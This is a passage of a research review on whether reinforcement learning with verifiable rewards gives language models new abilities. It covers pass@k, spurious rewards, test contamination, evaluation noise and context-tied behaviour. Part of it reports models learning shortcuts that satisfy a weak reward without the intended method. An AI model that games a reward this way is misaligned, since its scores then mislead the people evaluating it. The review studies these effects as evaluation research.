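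This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that RLVR only re-weights what the model already had. The clear gaps come from two tests with 30 problems each, and they depend on an automatic judge that may be more likely to approve a trained model's reasoning because it is tidier. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues support the re-weighting claim, though they cover even fewer competition problems. A model that finds no sound solution in 1,024 attempts might also still find one in 10,000.

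Wen and colleagues also repeated the *DAPO* training and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still had flawed reasoning.

### Why pass@k says little about multiple-choice tests

Luck raises pass@k far more when there are options to choose from. With four options, a random guesser has a pass@k of 90% at $k = 8$ and 99% at $k = 16$. With ten options, the guesser needs more samples but still reaches 99.9% at $k = 64$.

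The measure can even rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose the original model knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest. It answers 55% correctly on a single attempt, and more than 99% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. After training, it knows 60% of the answers but always gives the same wrong letter on the other questions, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. By pass@16, the trained model looks much worse, although it knows more of the answers. Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from their image tests.

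### Gains from random rewards

If training only brings out existing ability, an accurate reward may not be necessary. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
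| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. The correct reward also helped Qwen clearly more than the other rewards did on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

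Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even with spurious rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so something else must have changed too.

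Random rewards can also favour a habit, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping. A very likely token's probability can never rise enough to reach the upper clipping limit, but it can fall enough to reach the lower one. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so clipping blocks more of the downward pushes and the token becomes even more likely.

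*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. Gupta and Joshi describe another explanation, in which clipping is too weak to matter and strong models gain because they start with useful abilities. They consider the question open.

### Whether Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions

A simpler explanation is that the model had memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

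Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards work on MATH-500 by helping Qwen recall what it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

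There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the gains, because its problems require long calculations with decimals. Writing Python without running it may help with word problems but not with these calculations, so training with random rewards could fail to improve arithmetic scores even if it had brought out a real skill on MATH-500.

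Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat template considerably lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it already had without the template.

Contamination also affects the pass@k debate. Qwen2.5-7B could complete the text of 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given the first 60% of each, so recall may have helped the original models catch up with the trained ones. Recall can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also saw it with Llama and in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests. Anyone could run the same completion test on MedQA, whose questions and answers have been public for years.

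### Identical rewards, different models

The most informative newer evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pre-training. One came from the end of the main stage, which uses mostly web text. The other was trained on 5 billion more tokens from a curated mixture with more task-focused material. Each version generated a set of responses to synthetic mathematics problems, and a coin toss determined the rewards. The researchers then trained both versions on each set of responses, with the same rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

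| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the difference must come from the model, not their quality. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen.

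The average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs, but they are a fairer measure of what random rewards do. Picking the best of 16 runs requires the correct answers, which the coin toss was meant to exclude.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they randomised the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The model improved at mathematics without training on any real problems, which is hard to explain unless it already had the skill and training changed how readily the instruction triggers it.

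However, some versions from late in the main stage improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones, so an accurate answer key can produce gains that random rewards can't. The score before training was a poor guide to the score afterwards. Two versions that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

### Better scores without a better method

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two problems in which a program can check the solution as well as the answer. One was to fit as many activities as possible into a timetable without overlaps, and the other was to find the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers without changing their order. Each problem has exactly one best solution. The model gave both the solution and its length, but the reward in training depended only on the length.

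That reward is similar to one for choosing the right option letter, because the length is a small whole number and easy to guess. In 256 attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model gave the right length at least once for nearly every timetable problem, but found the right timetable at least once for only 14% of them.

Training raised that 14% to 64%. The most common timetable among the 256 attempts was right for 34% of the problems, up from 0.4%. The model therefore improved at work that earned no reward, and it solved many problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since the activities also had to be listed in a particular order.

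On the number lists, the same reward improved only the lengths the model gave. The model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and remained poor at naming the right numbers, even compared with the original model. Alam and Rastogi show that simple features of a list predict the trained model's answers well but don't predict the original model's at all, which they see as a sign of shortcuts. The trained model's failure to name the right numbers is better evidence of shortcuts, because the features include the results of approximate solution methods and so would also predict a perfect solver's answers.

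Rewarding the exact solution worked much better. The most common solution was then right for 72% of the timetables and 42% of the number lists. So whether training teaches a method depends partly on how much of the work the reward checks, and a reward for the correct option letter checks very little of it.

### Behaviour tied to a context

Training can also change when a model uses an ability. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this with a model first taught, through supervised fine-tuning, to behave differently in different contexts. The model received the same questions with one of two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning with either tag reduced performance with the other to zero.

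In the proposed mechanism, the model contains several policies, each linked to a context, and reinforcement learning selects the one that earns the most reward without changing the policies. The researchers built their model to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often this mechanism occurs in ordinary training.

A list of options could well be such a context. This might explain why the 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed model did so badly on open-ended questions and partly recovered when prompted to reason first. If this mechanism is at work, a test in the training format overstates how well the model will do elsewhere, while an unfamiliar format hides some of its ability.

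### Controls for multiple-choice training

Pass@k can't separate the two hypotheses on exam questions, so researchers need other evidence. They can check the reasoning, as Guo and colleagues did for a few hundred pairs of responses and Gu and colleagues did by having models count unsupported claims. They can also remove the answer options, as in the ReVeL study and the work of Taveekitworachai and colleagues.

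The multiple-choice studies appear to lack the random-reward controls that *Spurious Rewards* recommends. The closest is the GPQA experiment by Plesner and colleagues, in which the model improved about as much with 30% of the rewards reversed as with none reversed. Those rewards still favoured correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have done with random rewards.

A random-reward control would be easy to add. A trainer could keep the format check, replace the letter check with a coin toss, and repeat the run several times, since random rewards give very uneven results. The difference from the normal run would show what the answer key contributed. It would not show whether the model had gained new ability, so the reasoning and the open-ended answers need checking as well.

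A fair comparison also gives the original model a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat giving the original model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step, neither of which requires training. This matters for AlphaMed, whose untrained comparison model was apparently not asked to reason step by step. On the other hand, AlphaMed and the study by Guo and colleagues both used Llama models, for which Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit from random rewards. The gains in these two studies are therefore less likely to be specific to Qwen.

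### How much of a gain is noise

Many of the differences in this debate are small enough to be due to chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to sample responses. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8%.

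They recommend averaging at least 10 runs on such tests. When they re-evaluated published models this way, reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain to models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Base models gained more but often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions.

Some problems remain even with a larger test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking RL Evaluation*), who are not the group behind *HuatuoGPT-3*, trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both the test. On HeadQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 52.2% to 75.2% with the training questions and to 75.6% with the test questions. The gap was similarly small in mathematics and on MedQA.

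Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer a good measure of generalisation. Real generalisation would also produce a small gap, so the result is ambiguous by itself. But training on a tenth of the HeadQA training questions achieved about 90% of the gain, reaching 72.9%. That fits better with the model learning something common to all the questions, such as reasoning first and answering in the right form, than with it learning medicine question by question.

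To test how far the gains generalise, researchers trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of progressively less similar ones. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems.

The *standard error* gives a sense of how large a difference has to be. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions it is

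$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested their medical model on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. A score of 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 818} \approx 0.017$, or 1.7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about $1.7 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.4$ points if the errors are independent. An 8-point lead is more than three times that, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it.

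Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of them was right on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. Establishing a smaller lead would take many more questions. With two independent scores near 40%, a 1-point lead would equal two standard errors if each model answered about 19,000 questions.

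These figures cover only the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. Training the same model again with another seed can also change its score, and researchers can measure that effect only by repeating the training, not by using a larger test.
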